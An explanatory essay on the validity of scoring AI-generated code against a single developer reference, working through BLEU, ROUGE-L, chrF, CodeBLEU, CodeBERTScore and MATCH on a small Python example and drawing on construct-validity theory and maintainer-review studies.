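# Scoring generated code against a single reference when many answers are valid

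## What a score against a developer's answer is meant to measure

Reference-based scoring grades a language model's output by comparing it with an existing answer, called the reference. In research on programming tools, the reference usually comes from a software repository, which stores a project's code and the history of its changes. A researcher picks something a developer wrote, such as a function, a log statement (a line that records what a running program is doing), the resolution of two conflicting edits, or a comment on a colleague's change. The researcher hides it and gives the model the surrounding code or a description of the task. A formula then scores how similar the model's text is to the developer's.

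Suppose the task is to sum the positive numbers in a list, `xs`, and the developer committed one line of Python:

```python
return sum(x for x in xs if x > 0)
```

One model writes an explicit loop:

```python
total = 0
for x in xs:
    if x > 0:
        total += x
return total
```

Another model produces the developer's line with the greater-than sign reversed:

```python
return sum(x for x in xs if x < 0)
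```

For the list 3, −1, 4, the developer's line and the loop both give 7. The reversed line gives −1, and it is wrong for every list that contains a nonzero number. The loop is a valid alternative, meaning an output that meets the task's requirements but differs from the reference. A formula that counts shared characters or tokens (the names, keywords and symbols that make up code) will still score the reversed line well above the loop.

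Much of the method's appeal is that it takes little work. A repository supplies tasks already paired with answers, in quantities that nobody could write by hand. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Missing*, Shin, Wei and colleagues (2023) assembled 83,000 pairs of task descriptions and code from a collection of public notebooks on GitHub, and used the code already in the notebooks as the target. Scoring is then string comparison, so nobody has to read the code or set up a machine to run it.

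Asking people is much slower. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers from three open-source projects by the hour to judge 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Even then, it could not keep the projects' automatic checks active, because the changes applied to old versions of the code. Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig (2021), in *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language*, recruited 31 participants and logged more than 170 person-hours of activity to find out whether a programming assistant helped them.

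At the time of that experiment, researchers judged code generators mainly by overlap with developer-written code. For whole programming tasks, tests have since replaced overlap as the main measure. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, collected the nine coding benchmarks that appear in the reports for three of the newest frontier models. Seven of the eight they could analyse report a pass rate. Similarity scores are still used for outputs that have no natural test, such as review comments, and as a supplement where tests exist. According to *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, running the code determines whether it is correct, while similarity metrics measure how close a failed attempt came to a valid solution. More precisely, they measure how close it came to the one valid solution on file. For example,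 a loop that starts `total` at 1 instead of 0 is one character away from correct code but far from the developer's line.

### Three properties behind one number

Readers take a similarity score as evidence about at least three different properties of the output. Each property is a construct, the measurement term for what an evaluation is supposed to capture, as distinct from the number it produces.

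Functional correctness means the code behaves as required, which evaluators usually check by running tests. Agreement with the developer means the output matches what the developer chose, including structure and names that could easily have been different. Usefulness means a programmer working on the task is better off with the output than without it. An output can have any of these properties without the others, but the three often occur together, which makes it tempting to cover them all with one number.

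The line with the reversed sign matches the developer's answer almost entirely, but it is wrong. Its usefulness depends on whether the programmer notices the sign, which takes one keystroke to fix. A programmer who misses it will ship a wrong total.

METR's pull requests are the best evidence that code can be correct without the other two. Models wrote them for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source projects that an automated grader scores by running tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' judgement. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which the tests had missed. Others worked, but maintainers rejected them for code quality alone, because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The size of the gap shouldn't be assumed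 to hold for current systems, since the models date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each with no chance to respond to feedback.

Programmers can find generated code useful even when it is incorrect. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked 49 professional programmers to rate code that five models had written for short Python problems. One output, for counting even and odd numbers, failed its unit tests, but programmers found it useful because a short absolute-value check fixes it. Participants rated 90 of the 213 outputs that failed their tests (42%) at least somewhat useful, as they did all but 2 of the 77 that passed. They valued code that needed little repair. Ratings of value correlated at 0.94 with ratings of the effort needed to fix the code, and at 0.87 with perceived accuracy.

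The 42% does not estimate how often failing code is useful in general, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately over-sampled problems on which tests and similarity disagreed. Participants also judged each output with the correct solution beside it, which a working programmer would not have. But Shin and colleagues saw something similar with machine-learning code. Although most of the code their models generated was semantically incorrect, it helped developers write more correct programs by pointing them to the right library functions, but did not make them significantly faster.

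Full agreement with the developer doesn't guarantee acceptance either. METR also gave its reviewers 47 of the original human-written changes, all already merged by the projects, without saying who wrote them. The reviewers accepted about 68%. A model that reproduced those changes exactly would get a perfect similarity score, but the reviewers would have rejected about a third of them. They thought most of the rejected changes were close (they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to mergeable), so a good part of the disagreement is about taste in the final details, which is also much of what separates one valid answer from another.

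### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before programmers did, because they cannot measure a quality like anxiety directly and still have to show that an anxiety test measures it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the question its standard form. Sometimes a tester has an accepted criterion, such as later job performance, and can correlate the test with it. Sometimes the tester can define the whole universe of relevant items and sample from it. Construct validity matters when neither a criterion nor a universe of content is "accepted as entirely adequate" to define the quality in question. The investigator then has to argue from many pieces of evidence that the score reflects the construct and not something else. Cronbach and Meehl wanted investigators to state the degree of validity as definitely as they could, rather than simply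 declare the test valid.

Agreement with the developer, functional correctness and usefulness differ a good deal in how easily a score for them can be checked. Agreement hardly needs a separate criterion, because comparing the texts comes close to defining it. Tests are a fairly good criterion for functional correctness, though a test suite covers only the behaviour its author thought to check. Usefulness has no criterion that everyone accepts.

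Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The loop's low score may therefore be valid for a team that wants completions to match its house style of one-line expressions, since the loop does differ from that style. But a paper would be wrong to present the same score as a measure of whether the model can write working code.

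Older accounts treated content, criterion and construct validity as separate types that a tester could choose among. Messick combined them under construct validity, as different kinds of evidence for one interpretation of a score.

Content evidence concerns whether the tasks, and the features that the scoring takes into account, represent the whole construct. Messick calls a failure to do so construct underrepresentation. Berndt and colleagues see a risk of it in coding benchmarks whose labels refer to broad software engineering ability. Passing tests on implementation tasks gives little evidence that a model can understand requirements, design an architecture or review someone else's code.

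Criterion evidence comes from comparing the score with an outcome that people care about. In the ratings that Dibia and colleagues collected, passing the unit tests correlated with a programmer's sense of value at 0.62, and BLEU, a score built on overlapping token sequences, managed 0.36. The assistant that Xu and colleagues tested included a generator with state-of-the-art BLEU on a standard benchmark, and participants who had it finished their tasks neither significantly faster nor more correctly. (The assistant also included a code search engine, so this isn't a clean verdict on the generator.)

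A criterion used to validate a test can itself be poor. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and they see no reason to trust that rating more than the test it is supposed to validate. The judgments of maintainers who reject a third of the code already merged into their own projects should be treated with some of the same caution.

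Convergent evidence shows that separate ways of measuring one construct agree, and discriminant evidence shows that a score does not follow some other construct too closely. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, insisted on both, noting that tests had been discredited for correlating too highly with tests they were supposed to differ from. A code metric could fail in the same way. If a score meant to measure correctness rises whenever a model picks the developer's variable names, it partly measures naming.

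Messick distinguishes two forms of this contamination. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a history exam penalises slow readers who know their history. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes them too high, as when some candidates have already read the passage in a comprehension test. If the construct is correctness, the loop's score is too low because of the first, and the reversed line's score is too high because of the second. Like the candidates who had already read the passage, a model whose training data included the repository may reproduce the developer's line from memory.

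### A repeatable score can still be wrong

Similarity scores look trustworthy partly because the same formula applied to the same output and reference always returns the same number. This is reliability, which Campbell and Fiske define as agreement between two efforts to measure the same trait through maximally similar methods. They take agreement through maximally different methods as evidence of validity.

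By that standard, we learn very little when two overlap metrics both score the reversed line above the loop. Both compare tokens with the same reference, so their agreement is near the reliability end of the scale. Running the two programs on the list 3, −1, 4 is a different method, and it ranks the loop above the reversed line.

A larger dataset doesn't help with this either. Valid outputs score too low whenever their form differs from the reference, so the error remains in the average however many tasks are added. Averaging over thousands of tasks would cancel most of the error only if it were random. With ten thousand tasks, the average is very stable and its confidence interval is narrow, but the interval doesn't measure this error.

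Maintainer review is noisy, as the 68% acceptance rate for human changes shows, but it measures something much closer to usefulness than similarity to a reference does. Because METR had measured the human rate, it could adjust for this noise by dividing each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model at 34% counts as 50% of the human baseline. A paper that reports only similarity to a reference gives readers no baseline for a similar adjustment.

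### How often benchmark authors make the case

The best figures on current practice come from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of language-model benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by a language model left 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. The reviewers coded each article for how it defined the phenomenon it measured, chose tasks, scored answers and justified its claims.

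Of the articles, 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in the rest a reader cannot tell whether a small lead is due to chance. Exact matching against a stored answer was one of the metrics in 81.3% and the only metric in 40.7%. This is harmless for a multiple-choice question, which has one right letter, but on code it gives the loop no credit.

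If anything, 53.4% overstates how well the field justifies its benchmarks, because it includes articles that made only a thin case for validity, such as suggesting that their design captured what users want better than earlier ones had. The percentages are also approximate. When second reviewers recoded a sample of 46 articles, their agreement with the first reviewers was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Code generation made up only 5.7% of the phenomena, so these figures describe language-model benchmarks in general.

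Berndt and colleagues have newer evidence on coding in particular, from a much smaller sample. Of the eight benchmarks whose constructs they examined, two had explicit statements of what they were supposed to measure. For the other six, the researchers had to infer it from the tasks. They note that this does not show any of the benchmarks to be invalid.

Some papers acknowledge the problem. *CodeTeam* (2026) presents a system in which several language-model agents write a whole repository together. Its main score extends CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code. In its list of threats to construct validity, *CodeTeam* warns that a higher score does not guarantee that the repository will run, or that it is secure or maintainable. *CodeTeam* also tests the system on a second benchmark, which executes the code.

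## How reference scores are computed

Almost every score in this section compares the model's output (the candidate) with the reference and returns a number between 0 and 1. Different scores compare whole strings, characters, tokens, syntax trees, or vectors that a neural network computes from the code. MATCH, the most recent score, compares the candidate with the task description instead.

The example of summing the positive numbers in a list needs one more candidate:

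```python
return sum(n for n in xs if n > 0)
```

This is the developer's line with `x` renamed to `n`, and it behaves identically. Together with the loop, that makes two valid candidates, against one invalid one, the line with the reversed sign. The calculations below ignore spaces and line breaks. The reference then has 13 tokens:

`return` `sum` `(` `x` `for` `x` `in` `xs` `if` `x` `>` `0` `)`

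The reversed line and the renamed line also have 13 tokens each, and the loop has 18.

### Exact match and edit similarity

Exact match is 1 if the candidate and the reference are identical and 0 otherwise. Evaluators often ignore differences in whitespace. All three candidates differ from the reference in more than whitespace, so they score 0. The average over a benchmark is the share of tasks on which the model reproduced the developer's text.

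Edit similarity gives partial credit. It starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A common version divides that distance by the length of the longer text. With C for the candidate, R for the reference and vertical bars for length:

$$\text{edit similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(C, R)}{\max(|C|, |R|)}$$

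The reversed line needs one substitution, so it scores 1 − 1/13 = 0.92. The renamed line needs three and scores 0.77. Turning the reference into the loop takes 11 edits, because everything except the runs `for x in xs` and `if x > 0` has to change. The loop therefore scores 1 − 11/18 = 0.39.

The score depends on the unit being counted. When edit distance counts characters, the reversed line has one wrong character out of 25 and scores 0.96. Edit distance is older than the other scores here. *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence and Skip-Bigram Statistics* (Lin and Och, 2004) reports that translation researchers were using it by 1992 and later divided it by length to get word error rate.

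### BLEU

IBM built BLEU, which dates from 2002, for translation, where the main difficulty was that many answers are valid. Papineni (2002) notes in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that a sentence has many correct translations, which differ in word choice and order, and that word error rate would be sufficient if there were a single gold standard. BLEU therefore compares a translation with several professional ones at once and rewards matching phrases wherever they appear in the sentence.

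The calculation starts from n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each length from 1 to 4, the evaluator counts how many of the candidate's n-grams also occur in the reference and divides by the number of n-grams in the candidate. This is the n-gram precision. Without a further rule, a candidate consisting of `x` thirteen times would have perfect precision on single tokens. BLEU therefore clips the count: an n-gram earns credit at most as often as it occurs in the reference. The reference contains `x` three times, so the absurd candidate gets 3/13. As a formula, with g running over the candidate's distinct n-grams:

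$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min(\text{count}_C(g),\ \text{count}_R(g))}{\sum_g \text{count}_C(g)}$$

Precision alone would still reward a candidate that stops early, since `return sum` contains nothing that the reference lacks. BLEU deals with this through a brevity penalty, BP, which multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

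$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |C| > |R| \\ e^{\,1-|R|/|C|} & \text{if } |C| \le |R| \end{cases}$$

For the reversed line and the loop, the counts are:

| N-gram length | Reversed line (invalid) | Loop (valid) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12/13 | 10/18 |
| 2 | 10/12 | 6/17 |
| 3 | 8/11 | 4/16 |
| 4 | 7/10 | 2/15 |

In the reversed line, only the n-grams that contain the `<` fail to match. There is one of length 1, two of length 2, and three each of lengths 3 and 4. The `<` is too close to the end of the line for a fourth n-gram of length 4.

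The loop shares two runs of four tokens with the reference, `for x in xs` and `if x > 0`. Each run gives four matches of length 1, three of length 2, two of length 3 and one of length 4. The other two single-token matches are `return` and the `x` after `+=`. Clipping excludes the loop's second `0`, from the line that sets `total`, because the reference has only one.

The brevity penalty is 1 in both cases, since neither candidate is shorter than the reference. The scores are then:

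- Reversed line: (0.923 × 0.833 × 0.727 × 0.700)^(1/4) = 0.392^(1/4) ≈ 0.79
- Loop: (0.556 × 0.353 × 0.250 × 0.133)^(1/4) = 0.0065^(1/4) ≈ 0.28

So the wrong line gets almost three times the score of the correct loop.

### BLEU on one snippet with one reference

This calculation departs from BLEU's design in two ways. It scores a single snippet, and it has a single reference.

BLEU was designed to score a whole test corpus. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) adds up the clipped n-gram matches over all sentences before computing each precision, and it computes the brevity penalty from total lengths to leave some freedom in individual sentences. One sentence with no matching 4-gram therefore makes little difference to the corpus score. Lin and Och point out that such a sentence scores zero on its own, because BLEU uses the geometric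 mean of the precisions, which is zero if any of them is zero.

This happens to the renamed line, because its `n` appears in the fourth, sixth and tenth positions and every run of four tokens includes at least one of them. The line has 10 of 13 single tokens right, 6 of 12 pairs, 3 of 11 triples and 0 of 10 runs of four, so its BLEU score is 0. Changing one variable name in a correct program lowers the score more than reversing the comparison does. A very short snippet such as `i += 1` has only three tokens, so even a perfect copy contains no runs of four.

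Evaluators who score single snippets usually smooth the counts to avoid the zeros. If they replace the renamed line's zero matches with a tenth of a match, the line scores 0.18. If they instead add one to both the matches and the totals for every length above 1, it scores 0.33. Two papers can therefore report different BLEU scores for the same output, even if they split code into tokens the same way.

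Extra references relax the formula in two places. Papineni and colleagues clip each n-gram's count at the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference, and they set the brevity penalty using the reference closest in length to the output. If the loop were a second reference, a model that wrote it would score 1. With only one reference, the brevity penalty depends on the length of the developer's code. If the developer had committed the 18-token loop and the model had written the 13-token line, the penalty would be e^(1 − 18/13), or 0.68, which would reduce the score by about a third because the model's code is shorter.

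BLEU can work with a single reference in some uses. Papineni and colleagues had only one for their French, Spanish and Arabic tests, and BLEU scores still closely followed human ratings of the translation systems. But they were comparing whole systems, across 100 documents each for French and Spanish and 19 for Arabic, so their results don't show that BLEU can tell a good code snippet from a bad one.

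### ROUGE-L and chrF

ROUGE-L, which Lin and Och proposed in 2004, drops the requirement that matching tokens be adjacent. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of tokens that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing by the length of the candidate gives precision. ROUGE-L combines the two in an F-measure, a weighted average that is low if either one is low. With equal weights it simplifies to:

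$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{LCS}(C, R)}{|C| + |R|}$$

The reversed line shares 12 tokens with the reference in the same order and scores 0.92. The renamed line shares 10 and scores 0.77, because this score doesn't require four matching tokens in a row. The loop shares the eight tokens in its two matching runs and scores 16/31, or 0.52. Tokenisation can distort this score too. Software that discards punctuation, as is reasonable for prose, would delete both comparison signs and give the reversed line a perfect 1.

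Lin and Och wanted a score more sensitive to word order than BLEU. They compare two translations, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", against the reference "police killed the gunman". Each translation shares three words and one pair of adjacent words with the reference, so a version of BLEU limited to single words and pairs scores them the same. Their score, ROUGE-L, gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5.

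Order often matters less in code than it does in that sentence. A programmer could write these two lines in either order:

```python
lo = min(xs)
hi = max(xs)
```

If the model swaps two lines whose order doesn't affect the program's behaviour, BLEU is 0.83, because only n-grams that span a line break fail to match. ROUGE-L and edit similarity are both 0.67. ROUGE-L is more sensitive to order than BLEU, which improves it on translations but means this swap lowers its score more.

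The chrF score works on characters. It computes precision and recall for character n-grams of each length from 1 to 6, averages each over the six lengths, and combines the averages:

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\, P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here P is the average precision, R is the average recall, and β sets how much more recall counts. Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a help page for translation software, lists β = 2 and a maximum length of 6 as the defaults in the SacreBLEU library. With β = 2, recall counts twice as much as precision. Because chrF compares characters, it penalizes small changes to names less than a token-based score does. A token-based score gives no credit for `totals` in place of `total` because they are different tokens, but most of their character sequences are the same. If `x` is changed to `n`, the names themselves have no characters in common.

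The scores for all three candidates so far, with BLEU unsmoothed, are:

| Candidate | Exact match | Edit similarity | BLEU | ROUGE-L | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed line (invalid) | 0 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Renamed line (valid) | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Loop (valid) | 0 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

All four scores that give partial credit rank the only wrong candidate first. The example is deliberately awkward, so the table shows how the formulas behave but not how often they misrank real outputs.

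### CrystalBLEU

*CrystalBLEU* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2022) addresses a problem that BLEU has with code much more than with prose. Two unrelated programs in the same language, such as Java, share many n-grams because the language has verbose syntax and its programmers follow common conventions. These trivial matches raise every score and make it hard to distinguish similar programs from unrelated ones in the same language.

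The remedy is to exclude the most frequent n-grams in the language when computing BLEU. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of excluded n-grams at 500.

Ignoring frequent n-grams removes the credit code gets just for being in the same language as the reference, but it gives no new credit to a valid alternative. It could even lower the loop's score, because the loop matches the reference mostly on `for x in xs` and `if x > 0`, which are ordinary Python idioms. If parts of them are on the list of frequent n-grams, the loop loses most of the little credit it had, while the reversed line can still match on `return sum(x`.

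In a Java example from Zhou and colleagues, the reference searches a list for an element, counting as it goes, and returns the element's position. One candidate does the same with an indexed loop and is correct. Another copies the reference's loop but returns only true or false, so it solves a different problem. BLEU and CrystalBLEU both score the incorrect candidate higher than the correct one.

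### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, kept BLEU as one of four parts and added three that use knowledge of programming languages:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

The weighted BLEU part compares only single tokens and gives keywords (reserved words such as `return` and `for`) five times the weight of other tokens.

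The third part compares abstract syntax trees. A parser turns each program into a tree, in which a statement branches into the expressions that make it up. Ren and colleagues discard the leaves, because they hold the names, and compute the fraction of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate.

The fourth part compares data flow. It represents each program as a graph whose nodes are variables, with an edge wherever one variable's value comes from another. Before comparing the graphs, it renames the variables by order of appearance so that their original names don't affect the score. The score is the fraction of the reference's data-flow relations that the candidate also has.

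A function that computes the mean of an array shows what data flow adds. The reference ends with `return y`, while the candidate ends with `return x`, which is the wrong variable. BLEU is still 95.47 out of 100 and the syntax trees match completely, so data flow is the only one of the four parts that reflects the error.

In another of their examples, the candidate differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. It scores 75.71 on BLEU, 76.46 on the weighted part, and 100 on both syntax and data flow, so CodeBLEU with equal weights is 88.04. (The example's caption gives 68.14 for BLEU and 83.97 for CodeBLEU.) Ren and colleagues ended up recommending weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which would raise the score to about 95 and remove most of the penalty for renaming.

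The new syntax and data-flow scores also fail to detect the reversed sign. The syntax score ignores the leaves of the syntax tree, and a comparison sign is a leaf. The data-flow score tracks where values come from, which reversing the sign does not change. The reversed line therefore gets full marks on both. It also gets 0.79 for BLEU and 28/29 for weighted tokens, where the four keywords contribute 20 of the 29 points. With the recommended weights, its CodeBLEU is 0.98, well above its plain BLEU score.

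The renamed line also gets full marks for syntax and data flow, but its unsmoothed BLEU is 0 and its weighted token score is 26/29, for a total of 0.89. The loop would reach only 0.90 even if it matched the reference's syntax and data flow perfectly. It doesn't, because it builds its answer from assignments and a `for` statement where the reference has a single expression. Although the metric was designed to ignore differences in names, it still ranks the wrong program, with its reversed sign, above the renamed one.

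CodeBLEU also needs code that parses. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that produces the first line of a loop without the body. A programmer might find that line useful, but CodeBLEU cannot fully evaluate it.

### RUBY

RUBY, which Tran and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries the most abstract comparison first and falls back to simpler ones. Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025), in *MATCH*, describe the order:

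$$\text{RUBY}(C,R) = \begin{cases} \text{graph similarity} & \text{if both have dependence graphs} \\ \text{tree similarity} & \text{otherwise, if both have syntax trees} \\ \text{text similarity} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A program dependence graph connects each part of a program to the parts that supply its values or determine whether it runs. Two independent assignments are not connected, so swapping them doesn't change the graph. At the lowest level, the text comparison is a weighted edit distance over tokens, which is sensitive to order and names.

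RUBY has the advantage of always returning a number, even for code with a missing bracket, but that number can come from any of three methods. If an otherwise good candidate is missing a bracket, RUBY can't use the graph comparison and falls back to a method that also penalizes differences in wording. An average RUBY score over a benchmark mixes the three methods, so a system whose code parses more often may score higher or lower for reasons that have little to do with how well it solved the tasks.

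### CodeBERTScore

All the scores above treat two tokens or tree fragments as either the same or different. CodeBERTScore (Zhou et al.) instead measures how similar tokens are. It uses CodeBERT, a neural network trained on code, to turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers, also called an embedding). The vector depends on the whole snippet as well as the token itself, so a loop variable named `x` and one named `n` can have similar vectors if they play the same role.

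The calculation runs as follows. The evaluator joins the task description to the reference and, separately, to the candidate, and passes each through the network. The description's own vectors then drop out, as do those for brackets, commas and other punctuation, with an exception for arithmetic operators. For every remaining pair of a candidate token j and a reference token i, the evaluator computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way:

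$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

Each candidate token keeps its best match in the reference, and the average of these is precision. Each reference token keeps its best match in the candidate, and the average is recall:

$$P = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} \max_{i \in R}\, \text{sim}(i,j) \qquad R_{\text{ec}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \max_{j \in C}\, \text{sim}(i,j)$$

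Greedy matching pairs each token with its best match independently, so several tokens may share the same match. The sums don't depend on token order, so order affects the score only through the network's vectors.

Zhou and colleagues combine precision and recall in two ways. F1 weights them equally, while F3 treats recall as three times as important:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 P R_{\text{ec}}}{P + R_{\text{ec}}} \qquad F_3 = \frac{10 P R_{\text{ec}}}{9P + R_{\text{ec}}}$$

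F3 penalizes omissions more than F1 does. If a candidate has a precision of 0.95 but a recall of only 0.80 because it leaves something out, its F1 is 0.87 and its F3 is 0.81.

Raw CodeBERTScore values are high for almost any pair of programs. Zhou and colleagues sampled unrelated pairs of snippets and found an average similarity of 0.78 in Java and 0.76 in C++. They offer an optional rescaling, (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is this average, which turns a Java score of 0.90 into 0.55. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of candidates, which they consider more important than the absolute value. Scores also depend on which layer of the network supplies the vectors. They used layer 7 for Java and layer 11 for JavaScript, so a CodeBERTScore is hard to interpret without knowing its settings.

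Soft matching can align code that shares hardly any text. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, it pairs the pieces of `math.sqrt(x)` with those of `x ** 0.5`, since both compute a square root. In another, it pairs `shutil.rmtree(folder)` with `os.rmdir(folder)` because both delete a folder. But `os.rmdir` only works on an empty folder, while `shutil.rmtree` also deletes the contents. Whether the two calls are interchangeable depends on the task, and the vectors reflect only that they are related.

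The line with the reversed comparison is probably hard for CodeBERTScore to score correctly too. If the exception for arithmetic operators does not cover comparison signs, CodeBERTScore leaves out the wrong sign, and the error can lower the score only by changing the vectors of neighbouring tokens. If CodeBERTScore keeps the sign, it is only one token in an average, and its best match is likely to be the opposite sign in a nearly identical context.

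### Renaming, reordering and a different algorithm

Names and statement order are surface differences, and several of the metrics built for code deal with them reasonably well. A different algorithm is harder. Both of these lines add the whole numbers from 0 to `n`:

```python
return sum(range(n + 1))
return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

The second line has a BLEU score of 0.41 against the first, and nearly all of that score comes from `(n + 1)`. The match is a coincidence, because the expression is the end of a range in one line and a factor in a product in the other. Comparing syntax trees or dependence graphs does not help either, because they represent how a program computes its answer, and the two lines compute theirs differently.

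| Score | Renamed variable | Independent statements swapped | Different algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 |
| Edit similarity | Falls with each occurrence | Falls | Usually falls a lot |
| BLEU | Falls, sometimes to 0 | Falls slightly | Usually falls a lot |
| ROUGE-L | Falls with each occurrence | Falls | Usually falls a lot |
| chrF | Falls, less if the names share characters | Falls slightly | Usually falls a lot |
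| CrystalBLEU | Falls, as with BLEU | Falls slightly | Usually falls a lot |
| CodeBLEU | Falls in the two text parts only | Falls slightly | Usually falls in all four parts |
| RUBY | Falls in the text comparison; otherwise depends on whether nodes carry names | No change in the graph comparison; falls in text | Falls |
| CodeBERTScore | Usually falls slightly | Usually falls slightly | Falls, unless the network relates the two methods |

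### MATCH

Ghoummaid and colleagues avoid the problem of the developer's choices by leaving the reference out. MATCH takes the task description t and the candidate code k, converts each into a single vector, and returns the cosine between the two:

$$\text{MATCH}(t,k) = \cos(e_t, e_k)$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. A network trained on prose and another trained on code produce the initial vectors. A further layer then maps both into a shared space where they can be compared. In the simpler version, this layer transforms each vector separately. In the other, which uses cross-attention, the representation of the code also depends on the description, and vice versa.

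Description and code have no words that must coincide, so the network has to learn what counts as a match. Ghoummaid and colleagues train it by contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of good pairs together and pushes those of bad pairs apart. When the training labels are simply right or wrong, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 1 - \text{MATCH}(t,k) & \text{if the code is correct} \\ \max(0,\ \text{MATCH}(t,k) - m) & \text{if it is incorrect} \end{cases}$$

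Incorrect code adds to the loss only if it scores above the margin m. With a margin of 0.1, a wrong program that scores 0.5 adds 0.4 to the loss, and one that scores 0.05 adds nothing. For labels on a scale from 0 to S, such as ratings by programmers, training instead rescales MATCH to run from 0 to 1, divides the rating by S, and reduces the squared difference between the two.

The formula doesn't penalise renaming, reordering or a different algorithm, and it compares both the loop and the developer's line with the same description. Their scores may still differ, because the trained network may well have learned to favour styles that were common among the correct examples. The reversed line is still only one character away from correct code, and a network that compresses a whole program into one vector can easily miss the difference.

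Without a reference, what the score measures depends on the training labels. Ghoummaid and colleagues train some versions of MATCH on whether code passed its tests, and another on experienced developers' ratings. The architecture is the same, but the first kind learns to predict functional correctness and the other something closer to usefulness, so their scores measure different things. The researchers warn that MATCH tends to give high scores to code with minor typos if it is otherwise sound, which is fine if a programmer will fix the typo but not if the score is meant to show whether the code runs. They are also unsure how well MATCH performs on entirely new kinds of task. To check it on such tasks, an evaluator without references would need labelled examples, which come from running tests or asking people.

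## Why one reference lowers the scores of valid outputs

Most evaluations do keep the reference, and some simple arithmetic shows how far that can lower a score. Take a scoring rule that either accepts or rejects each output, as exact match does. Let q be the share of a model's outputs that are valid. The rule accepts a share c of the valid outputs, its credit rate, and a share f of the invalid ones, its false credit rate. The observed score S is the share of all outputs that it accepts:

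$$S = qc + (1-q)f$$

Suppose 60 of 100 outputs are valid, and the rule accepts half of the valid outputs and 5% of the invalid ones. It accepts 30 valid outputs and 2 invalid ones, so S is 0.32 although q is 0.6.

Subtracting S from q separates the two kinds of mistake:

$$q - S = q(1-c) - (1-q)f$$

The first term is the share of outputs that are valid but rejected, and the second is the share that are invalid but accepted. S falls below q exactly when q(1 − c) exceeds (1 − q)f. In the example, 30 outputs are wrongly rejected and only 2 are wrongly accepted, so S is below q.

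A reader who knows only S can't work out q. A model with 30% valid outputs would also score 0.32 if the rule had the same f but accepted 95% of valid outputs. An evaluator who has measured c and f on a sample can solve the equation for q. But c and f depend on the tasks and on what the model writes, so c can differ between two systems on the same benchmark.

### When a score is a lower bound

It is tempting to say that a score against one reference is a lower bound, meaning that the model's real success rate is at least that high. If f is zero, this is right, because S is then qc, which can't exceed q. If f is above zero, it holds only when

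$$q \ge \frac{f}{1-c+f}$$

The evaluator can't check this condition directly, because q is the unknown. With c at 0.5 and f at 0.05, the threshold is about 9%. With f at 0.2, it is about 29%. The table gives S for several models under rules that all accept half of the valid outputs:

| Valid outputs (q) | S if f = 0 | S if f = 0.05 | S if f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 7.3% | 21.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 14% | 26% |
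| 60% | 30% | 32% | 38% |
| 90% | 45% | 45.5% | 47% |

The claim is least reliable for weak models and hard tasks, where most outputs are invalid and even a small f adds up. A more lenient rule may not help, because it usually raises both f and c.

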